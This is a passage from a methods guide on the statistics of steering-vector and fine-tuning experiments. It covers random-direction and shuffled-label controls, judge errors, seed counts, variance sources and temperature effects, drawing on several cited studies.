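Jung and colleagues used a single random direction and acknowledge that it is a limited control. A different one might have raised the share of relationship events or left it unchanged. If the effects of random directions were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 7 points, about 22% of them would change the behaviour by less than 2 points, so a researcher who tried only one could easily conclude that random directions have no effect. As with a single adapter, collecting more answers wouldn't solve this.

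Researchers therefore need many random directions, whose effects form a null distribution: the spread of results from interventions with no relevant content. They can then rank the real vector within it:

1. Draw k random directions and match each to the real vector in norm or KL divergence.
2. Measure every direction's effect on the same prompts, with the same settings and number of answers.
3. Count the random directions whose effect is at least as large as the real vector's, and call this number b.
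4. Calculate p = (b + 1)/(k + 1).

If the real vector were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(k + 1), which is therefore the smallest p-value this test can give:

| Random directions (k) | p if none matches the real vector | p if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
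| 19 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 320 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

With only one random direction for comparison, the p-value cannot be below 0.5, however large the difference. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* used ten random erasures, so the lowest p-value it could get was 0.09. The random erasures changed accuracy by +0.3 points, compared with −3.6 for the real one.

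Raj drew 20 control directions of each kind per setting and counted how often the real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls. With only 20 values, software usually places that percentile between the largest and second largest, so a meaningless vector would exceed it between 5% and 10% of the time, not 2.5%. Raj sensibly reports these counts as descriptive, without claiming statistical significance.

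The test is also unfair if the layer and strength were tuned only for the real vector. A researcher who tries 160 combinations, keeps the best and then compares the real vector with random directions at that setting gives the real vector 160 chances. The random directions should go through the same search, or the comparison should use new prompts. Raj used new prompts, and the real vectors' average gain was almost the same (12.4 points, compared with 12.5 on the search prompts).

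### Vectors built from shuffled labels

A steering vector also differs from a random direction in that it comes from real activations, and directions in which activations normally vary may affect the model more than arbitrary ones. To control for this, researchers can rebuild the vector from the same examples after randomly shuffling the labels that mark which examples show the behaviour. This keeps the data and calculation the same but removes the link between the labels and the behaviour.

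SteerScope's Random method tests whether a steering effect depends on the labels by splitting the examples into two random groups and subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. In Yang and colleagues' test with 24 examples per concept, these shuffled vectors changed the overall score by −0.017 on the 2-billion-parameter model and +0.007 on the 9-billion-parameter model, compared with gains of 0.027 and 0.209 for the ordinary difference of means. Nearly all of the gain on the larger model therefore depended on having the right labels. Three of the 23 methods in the benchmark gained less than the shuffled vectors on that model.

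Luo and colleagues compared a vector against sycophancy with 320 directions of each of three kinds. The real vector moved the logit difference in the intended direction by 4.23 on average:

| Control directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Number that matched the real vector | p-value | p-value corrected for three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation in the activations | 3.84 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
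| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

One in 20 of the purely random directions had more than half the effect of the real vector. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance for the corrected p-value. The vector met it against both kinds of random direction but narrowly missed it against shuffled labels. Their first attempt, with 100 draws, could not have met this threshold because the smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. The vector also failed a stricter test of its effect on the prompts where it worked worst, against all three kinds of control.

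The failure against shuffled labels is less damaging than it looks. These researchers shuffled by reversing each contrast pair with a probability of one half. If d_i is the difference in activations for pair i, the shuffled vector is

v = (1/n) Σ_i ε_i d_i

where each ε_i is randomly +1 or −1. Suppose all n differences were identical. The signs would rarely cancel completely, and whatever remained would point exactly along the real vector or exactly against it. The remainder would be short, but rescaling it to the proper strength would turn it into the real vector or its opposite.

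Real contrast pairs are less uniform, but the same thing happens to a degree. About a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. The four that matched its effect had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were mostly near copies of it. Adding more pairs doesn't solve this, because it shrinks the shuffled vector's component along the real vector at the same rate as the rest of the shuffled vector.

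Reversing exactly half of the pairs would cancel whatever all the differences share. Luo and colleagues did this within blocks of 16 pairs in a later experiment, but they caution that measuring the remaining similarity would take a separate analysis. Researchers who use shuffled labels should at least report how similar the shuffled vectors are to the real one, since this requires no extra model runs.

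Random directions and shuffled labels would not have caught a flaw like the one in the financial data. A formality vector made from emails and text messages may also capture their difference in length. Shuffling the labels removes both differences, so the real vector will outperform the shuffled ones even if it only makes the model write more. To rule this out, researchers need contrast pairs in which both texts are the same length.

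### Damage that looks like an effect

An effect can also recur with every seed because the vector makes the model less coherent. A less coherent model may refuse less, invent more facts or give fewer harmful answers.

A cheap check is to steer in both directions. Let E₊ be the change in the score when the researcher adds the vector and E₋ the change when the researcher subtracts it. If the vector's content has an effect c that reverses with the sign, and the disturbance has an effect g that doesn't, then

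c = (E₊ − E₋)/2 and g = (E₊ + E₋)/2

In addition to the multiple-choice tests, Raj had the four models write free answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A judge scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4. Applying the formulas to the average scores gives:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | c | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
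| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

The sycophancy vector worked as intended. The hallucination vector made the models invent more whether Raj added or subtracted it, which suggests general damage. Adding it produced a rise of 0.22, which might have been mistaken for success if Raj hadn't also tested subtraction. The comparison between adding and subtracting is rough, because Raj chose the strength separately for each direction and a score with fixed limits may not respond evenly. For comparison, reversing Luo and colleagues' sycophancy vector changed its effect on the logit difference from +4.23 to −3.90, so nearly all of that effect reversed.

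Tests meant to detect damage can also miss it. Raj had chosen strengths that were expected to lower accuracy by no more than 3 points on any of three standard benchmarks. Accuracy still fell by an average of 10.2 points on grade-school mathematics problems, which were not among those benchmarks, though with only 64 problems, most of the individual falls were within the range of chance. Raj also had to exclude 12 of the 288 sets of answers, all from Llama 3.1, because some steered answers never ended.

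### Errors by the judge

Collecting more answers doesn't remove a judge's systematic errors. Suppose a judge correctly flags a share s of misaligned answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If the true misalignment rate is r, the measured rate is

sr + f(1 − r)

If s and f are the same with and without the intervention, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (s − f). With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a true rise of 10 points appears as 8.5, a fairly minor error. The error is more serious when the intervention changes the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of short harmless answers and 8% of long ones, and an adapter makes a harmless model write long answers instead of short ones. The measured misalignment rate will then rise by 6 points with every training seed and at every temperature.

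Checks on judges often can't detect this. Yang and colleagues rely on an earlier validation of their judge, in which five people each scored 30 answers. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.58, about the same as the human scores correlated with each other (0.57). But all the answers came from steered models, so the validation doesn't show whether the judge is equally accurate on unsteered text.

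Luo and colleagues compared an automatic judge with three human raters on free-form answers and found that the judge wasn't accurate enough (its F1 score, averaged over the labels, was 0.562 out of 1). The human ratings supported the claim that steering improved factual correction in a DeepSeek model, but not in Qwen. To find judge errors that depend on the intervention, people would need to rate a sample of answers from the steered model, the unsteered model and the controls, without knowing which is which.

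## How many seeds, samples and temperatures a claim needs

Even with good controls and a reliable judge, an effect measured on too few adapters, prompts or answers may be due to chance. Researchers can estimate how many they need before they start. The numbers depend on whether the claim is about one adapter, a recipe or a range of temperatures.

### Four sources of variance

Suppose researchers train S adapters with different seeds, test each of them on the same N prompts and sample K answers to every prompt. Wang's split into prompt noise and sampling noise then needs two more terms, and the variance of the average effect is

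V_seed/S + V_prompt/N + V_seed×prompt/(SN) + V_sampling/(SNK)

V_seed measures how much the average effect differs between adapters, and V_prompt how much it differs between prompts. V_seed×prompt is large if one adapter performs poorly on prompts where another performs well. V_sampling is the variance between one adapter's answers to the same prompt. For steering vectors, S is the number of separate extraction samples.

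Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the last term. The Greek adapters' scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds, so with three adapters the first term is 4.4²/3, or about 6.5. The standard error is therefore at least √6.5, or about 2.5 points, however large K is.

To see how the terms combine, suppose the other three standard deviations are 20 points between prompts, 15 for the seed-by-prompt term and 40 between answers. These three numbers are invented:

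| Adapters | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 300 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 3,000 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 300 | 1 | 3,000 | 2.0 |

The last three designs use the same number of answers, but the one with ten adapters is the most precise. It also requires seven more training runs, which usually cost more than generating the answers.

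The standard errors in the table apply only if the researchers sampled the original model so often that its noise is negligible. The researchers compare every adapter with the same baseline, so training more adapters doesn't make the baseline more precise. With one baseline answer per prompt, the standard error in the first row would rise from 4.1 to 5.7 points. A sensible rule is to collect about as many answers from the original model as from all the adapters together.

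The K answers also need different sampling seeds. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) repeated its tests many times with one fixed seed and found that the score often stopped changing after a few repeats. Using different seeds changed the score much more, especially on small test sets. Repeating a test with the same seed can therefore make a result look stable without making it more precise.

### Measuring the terms

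*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured these sources of variance in small reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. It compared two agent designs, one with memory and one without, on the task of finding and picking up a ball in a grid world. Each design had 30 training seeds, and every trained agent attempted the same 64 test maps several times. The same calculation can be used for language models, although the numbers will not carry over.

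Agents with a memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than agents without one. With one attempt per map, chance in the attempts accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in this gap from seed to seed, so adding attempts helped little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, a researcher would need 43 seeds with one attempt per map, or 36 with three.

The prompt term matters only if the claim extends beyond the prompts tested. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are published, where only performance on those questions matters. Estimating the gap between the agents to within 5 points took 21 seeds for the 64 test maps, but 178 for maps in general. Adding test maps would have been far more efficient than adding seeds. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also separate these sources of variance in *Expanding the AI Evaluation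 Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They call a score on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider population of questions generalized accuracy.

Turning a score into a yes-or-no verdict can waste much of the data. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, meaning its success rate passed a threshold at two consecutive checks during training. About 76% of the variation in this verdict was evaluation noise, and replaying the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with a memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in success rate took 11 seeds, while detecting one in the share of agents that acquired the task took 93. The rule that labels a model dangerous above a 6% misalignment rate could have the same problem.

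### Calculating the number of seeds

Suppose researchers compare two recipes by training n adapters with each. If the scores of adapters from the same recipe have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, it has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time. To have a 90% chance of success, the true difference Δ has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger:

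Δ = (1.96 + 1.28) σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (3.24σ/Δ)²

The largest effect reported in the Greek study is 6.3 points. With σ = 4.4, detecting a difference of that size takes 2 × (3.24 × 4.4/6.3)² = 10.2, rounded up to 11 adapters per recipe. Detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes 40 per recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives the same figures and says that its researchers lacked the resources to train that many adapters in either case.

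The answer depends heavily on σ. This table uses the spreads from three adapter studies, with a minimum of two seeds because one can't reveal any spread:

| True difference | σ = 0.3 (self-distilled mathematics) | σ = 2.0 (prompt safety, conventional learning rate) | σ = 4.4 (Greek reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 points | 2 | 9 | 40 |
| 6.3 points | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 points | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The formula treats σ as known. Having to estimate it adds about one adapter per recipe to the larger numbers and proportionally more to the smallest.

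A bigger problem is that a pilot with three seeds gives a very imprecise estimate of σ. The Greek study's 95% interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting a difference of 6.3 points could take anywhere from 3 to 406 adapters. Three pilot runs can show that a problem exists, but researchers should recalculate the number of adapters needed as more runs finish.

Comparing adapters with the original model takes fewer runs because the original model has no training seed to vary. This removes the factor of 2, so detecting a 6.3-point effect takes about 8 adapters, allowing for the fact that σ is estimated. The factor of 2 returns if researchers compare the adapters with matched controls instead.

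### What a few seeds can show

Many researchers can run only three to six seeds, which is enough for some conclusions. If an intervention had no effect, each adapter's measured effect would be equally likely to be positive or negative. With S seeds, one adapter per seed, the chance that all the effects agree in sign would be 2 × (1/2)^S. This gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06 for five seeds and 0.03 for six, so a test based only on signs needs at least six seeds to reach the usual 5% threshold.

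Researchers may also want to know whether a recipe ever fails. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in S runs is (1 − f)^S. With five runs, this chance stays above 5% until f reaches 45%, so a recipe that succeeds five times could still fail almost half the time.

| Seeds | p-value if all agree in sign | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a failure that affects one run in three |
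|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 63% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 45% | 13% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 26% | 2% |
| 15 | 0.00006 | 18% | 0.2% |

It would take 29 runs without a failure to show with the same confidence that a recipe fails in less than 10% of runs. When an event never occurs in n trials, a common shortcut is to use 3/n as the upper limit on its rate, but this is accurate only for larger n. It works well for the 1,000 Greek questions on which the original model never reasoned in Greek, giving a limit of 0.3%. For five seeds it gives 60%, which is much too high.

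The sign test does not use the sizes of the effects. If five adapters have effects of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 points, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.0001. The t-test assumes the effects roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful if adapters fall into two groups.

Both tests also assume that the measured effects are independent, which they aren't if all the adapters share one noisy baseline. Suppose the intervention does nothing, but the original model's measured score is 3 points too low by chance. Every adapter will then seem to raise the score by 3 points, and all five or six effects will have the same sign.

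### Pairing by seed

One way to avoid the shared baseline is to pair each adapter with its own control trained with the same seed, so that both start from the same random weights and see their examples in the same order. Researchers then calculate one difference per seed and analyse those differences.

Pairing reduces the noise only if the seed affects both runs in a similar way. If ρ is the correlation between paired runs, pairing multiplies the number of seeds needed by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve it. Reveron-Fonseca paired the two types of agent by seed, but this reduced the noise very little. The two agents' success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so the gap between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of about 12.0 points. The published seed counts imply a standard deviation of about 11.6 for the paired gaps.

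The two types of agent had different networks, so a shared seed could not make all their starting weights the same. Pairing by seed might work better for two adapters of the same rank on the same base model, though their training could still diverge after a few hundred steps. Trying it takes almost no extra effort, as long as the seed controls the same things in both runs.

Researchers can use an exact test that takes the sizes of the paired differences into account. They calculate the average difference for all 2^S combinations of signs and count how often it is at least as far from zero as the observed average. This test assumes that each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign if the intervention had no effect. Its smallest possible p-value is the same as in the sign test, so it also needs at least six seeds.

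### Resampling seeds and prompts

A bootstrap can combine the uncertainty from seeds and prompts in one interval:

1. Draw S adapters at random from the S that were trained, allowing repeats.
2. Draw N prompts in the same way, and use this one set of prompts for every adapter drawn.
3. Calculate the average effect.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing separate prompts for each adapter in the second step would be a mistake, because all the adapters answered the same prompts. An unlucky choice of prompts affects them all, and separate draws would treat that shared error as if it averaged out across adapters. If the claim concerns only the prompts tested, researchers can skip the second step, as Reveron-Fonseca did for a fixed set of maps.

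The method assumes that the trained adapters are a fair sample of those the recipe could produce and that there are enough of them, so it works badly with three. The Greek adapters scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. When three adapters are drawn with repeats, one of the 27 equally likely draws picks the worst adapter all three times, and another picks the best. Each has a 3.7% chance, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. With three values from any continuous distribution, that range contains the true median only 75% of the time. A t-interval for the average Greek score, which allows for having only three runs, is 62.9 to 84.7 instead of 68.7 to 76.4.

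### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates all the terms at once. For a test at several temperatures, the score y of one answer could be written as

y = μ + τ_T + b_x + z(β + δ_T + a_s + c_x + g_sx) + e

where z is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it. Without the intervention, the expected score depends on an overall average μ, the temperature (τ_T) and the prompt (b_x). The average effect of the intervention is β, and δ_T is the extra effect at temperature T compared with a reference temperature. The effect can also differ between seeds (a_s), prompts (c_x) and combinations of the two (g_sx), whose variances are the first three in the nested formula. The sampling noise is e.

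Seeds and prompts are random effects because researchers want to generalize beyond the ones they used. Temperature is a fixed effect because researchers choose particular values and want to know what happens at each. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes the same choice and compares temperature to a "dose".

Messing's model assumes that the prompt variants are interchangeable, that interactions between more than two factors are negligible, and that the random effects are independent and average zero. Standard software also assumes that the random effects follow a bell curve, an assumption that would fail for adapters that fall into two groups. With only three or four seeds, the software can estimate the variance between seeds as zero, which makes the interval much too narrow. For yes-or-no labels, the usual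 version of the model expresses effects in log-odds instead of percentage points.

Such a model is most useful after a small pilot, because it shows where extra effort would help. Messing had three language models judge 141 answers to safety prompts. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular answers added 16.7%. Temperature and prompt wording contributed almost nothing. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with 120 times the original cost reduced the error by only another 5%.

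On a multiple-choice test without a judge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as dividing the same budget as the pilot suggested. The best division between prompts, judges and repeats therefore depends on the experiment. In two of Messing's applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Those figures don't include variation between training seeds, so the gap could be wider for claims about a training recipe.

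Researchers can report each source of variance separately. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) recommends this after finding that variation between one model's answers to the same prompt made up 11% to 34% of the total. Those figures may include the effects of changes on the provider's servers as well as sampling noise.

### Testing whether temperature changes an effect

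An interaction between intervention and temperature means that the effect differs between temperatures. For two temperatures, it is

(score with − score without, at T₂) − (score with − score without, at T₁)

It needs four measurements, because the original model's score can also change with temperature.

A claim that an effect changes with temperature needs a test of the difference between the effects. A common mistake is to test the effect separately at each temperature and compare which results are significant. Suppose a steering vector has an effect of 6 points under greedy decoding and 3 points at temperature 1, each with a standard error of 2.5. The first effect is significant (p = 0.02) and the second isn't (p = 0.23), but this doesn't show that the vector works only under greedy decoding. The difference between the effects is 3 points with a standard error of 3.5 (p = 0.40), so the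 data are consistent with no change.

An effect can also be significant at both temperatures and still differ significantly between them. With the same standard errors, effects of 20 and 8 points are both significant, and so is the 12-point difference. A paper that says only that the effect was significant at both temperatures would leave out that it fell by more than half.

In their work on prompt safety, Alderete and colleagues tested whether training a model to write a reason after its label helps LoRA more than full fine-tuning. It improved LoRA's accuracy by 4.00 points (95% interval 2.56 to 5.44) and full fine-tuning's by 1.27 points (−0.01 to 2.54), the latter just short of significance. The difference between the two gains was 2.73 points (0.88 to 4.59). They call this moderate evidence of an interaction because the difference passed only one of two corrections for multiple comparisons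 and was clear only at the end of training.

If the measurements at two temperatures are independent, the difference between the effects at those temperatures (the interaction) has a standard error √2 times that of a single effect. To detect a difference half as large as the effect, researchers need about eight times as many answers at each temperature as they needed to detect the effect.

A temperature comparison may need fewer training seeds than a precise estimate of the recipe's average effect if it uses the same adapters and prompts at every temperature. If one training seed makes an adapter's effect 5 points larger at all temperatures, those 5 points cancel when the effect at one temperature is subtracted from the effect at another. Only differences in how the adapters respond to temperature remain.

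Researchers should also state in advance which scale they will use to compare effects. Suppose an adapter raises the misalignment rate from 2% to 4% at one temperature and from 20% to 40% at another. In percentage points, the effect is ten times as large at the second temperature, but the rate doubles in both cases. On the log-odds scale, even a fixed shift in the logits should produce some interaction with temperature.

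With five temperatures there are ten pairs to compare, so one pair may look different by chance. Testing once whether all five effects are equal avoids this, as does lowering the significance threshold for each pair to 0.005. Fitting a straight line across the temperatures is another option, but it can miss an effect that peaks at a middle temperature, as the effect on a choice between two tokens sometimes does.

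### Showing that an effect stays the same

A non-significant interaction may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect a difference between temperatures. To claim that temperature makes no difference, researchers need an equivalence test.

To test whether a difference is small enough to ignore, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below minus the margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and the margin. An interval entirely outside that range shows a difference that matters, and one that crosses either end of the range is inconclusive.

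Alderete and colleagues set an equivalence margin of ±2 points before comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. At the conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points (90% interval 1.17 to 2.95), which was inconclusive. At the rates chosen by search, the difference was −0.37 points (−0.75 to 0.00), so the methods were equivalent. With a margin of ±3 points, the first result would have counted as equivalent, and with ±1 as not equivalent. Researchers therefore have to fix the margin before seeing the data.

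Such a test would be useful for Mráz and Shenk's conclusion that sampling preserved the size of their steering effect. The gap between their strongest positive and negative steering fell by 8.6 points at temperature 0.8. Their data could not have shown equivalence within a margin of ±5 points, because the drop itself exceeds that margin, but might have shown it within ±15.

Narrow equivalence margins require many answers. Suppose the misalignment rate is about 30% in all four conditions, temperature makes no difference, and all the answers are independent. An 80% chance of showing equivalence within ±5 points then requires about 2,900 answers per condition, and a margin of ±2 points requires about 18,000. Using the same prompts in every condition would reduce these numbers somewhat.

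### Choosing the best setting

Researchers who try many strengths or temperatures and report the best result will usually exaggerate the effect, because the best result is partly due to luck. If five settings are equally good and each measurement has an independent error of 2 points, the highest measurement will be about 2.3 points too high on average. With 20 settings, it will be about 3.7 points too high. Measurements on the same prompts share some of their errors, so the real bias is usually smaller.

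Alderete and colleagues first searched for a better LoRA learning rate on their test questions. Accuracy seemed to rise by 1.04 to 1.34 points, but they calculated that picking the best rate on those questions could by itself produce a gain of 1.03 points, so this search could not show that the improvement was real. They then repeated the search on separate questions and retrained with new settings. LoRA's accuracy rose by 1.88 points on the test questions, so the improvement was real.

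Selecting a steering strength at one temperature can also create a false temperature effect. Suppose researchers choose the best strength under greedy decoding, then test it at temperature 0.8 on the same prompts. That strength may have scored best partly because greedy decoding happened to pick the right answer when two answers were nearly tied. Sampling won't fully reproduce those lucky picks, so the steering effect will appear to shrink at 0.8 even if it doesn't depend on temperature. Choosing the strength at 0.8 would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

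The simplest remedy is to choose the strength on separate calibration prompts, write it down and use it at every temperature tested. If the best strength may depend on temperature, researchers can choose one for each temperature on the calibration prompts, but they should say so, because the comparison then reflects changes in both temperature and strength. Reveron-Fonseca went further, using three training seeds that appeared nowhere else for the learning-rate search and 64 new maps for the final comparison, which stayed sealed until the analysis was fixed.

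Researchers who have no prompts left for a separate test can publish the results for every setting they tried. The best setting's score will still be biased, but readers can see whether nearby settings gave similar results. If one strength works well but the strengths just above and below it do nothing, its result is probably due to chance.

### When only one training seed is affordable

Researchers can't measure how much a recipe's results vary from a single adapter, but they can borrow a standard deviation from similar work. If it is 4.4 points, the difference between two single adapters has a standard error of 6.2 points from training alone. That difference would have to exceed 12.2 points to be significant, even with unlimited answers from each adapter. This estimate is reliable only if the borrowed value fits the new recipe, and published values range from 0.3 to 4.4 points.

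In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also varied more between the last few checkpoints of a single run, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Scoring the last few checkpoints of an adapter could therefore show, without more training, which measures are noisy.

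This doesn't replace a second seed. The correlation can show which benchmarks are noisier, but the spread across checkpoints may not equal the spread across seeds, and nobody has shown that the correlation holds for adapters or misalignment rates. The checkpoints also all come from the same run, so if one run in three fails as the Greek adapter with seed 43 did, the last checkpoints of a successful run wouldn't reveal it.

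Comparisons between single runs are unreliable. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2021 simulation of machine-learning experiments in which such comparisons showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed about three-quarters of real improvements.

### Minimum checks

The table below combines the calculations and experiments discussed so far and is not a published standard. A sign test needs at least six seeds to reach significance, and a comparison with random directions needs at least 19 of them to reach a p-value of 0.05. Detecting small effects or rare failures takes more. A claim that a recipe works at every temperature has to meet the requirements in both the second and third rows.

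| Claim | Minimum checks | What to report with only one seed |
|---|---|---|
| This particular vector or adapter changes behaviour | Test the same prompts with and without it, at a stated temperature. Sample the original model as often as the changed one. Give an interval that covers prompts and sampling. To attribute the effect to its content, compare a vector with at least 19 random directions, or an adapter with matched controls. | One seed is enough to show the change. Identify the exact file and make no claim about the recipe. |
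| This recipe changes behaviour | Train at least six adapters with different seeds, or make at least six vectors from separate samples of examples. Give adapters an equal number of matched controls. Publish every result, including failed runs, and calculate the interval from one number per seed. | Describe the result as one adapter's or one vector's. State that the interval leaves out variation between training runs or extractions. For an adapter, add the spread over its last checkpoints and the smallest difference that a borrowed standard deviation would make detectable. |
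| The effect holds at other decoding settings | Run the same interventions and the original model on the same prompts at three or more temperatures, including greedy decoding and the temperature users will get. Choose the strength on other prompts. Report the interaction with its interval, and claim "no change" only if the 90% interval lies inside a margin fixed in advance. | Make the same checks, but limit the conclusion to that adapter or vector. Another one may respond differently to temperature. |
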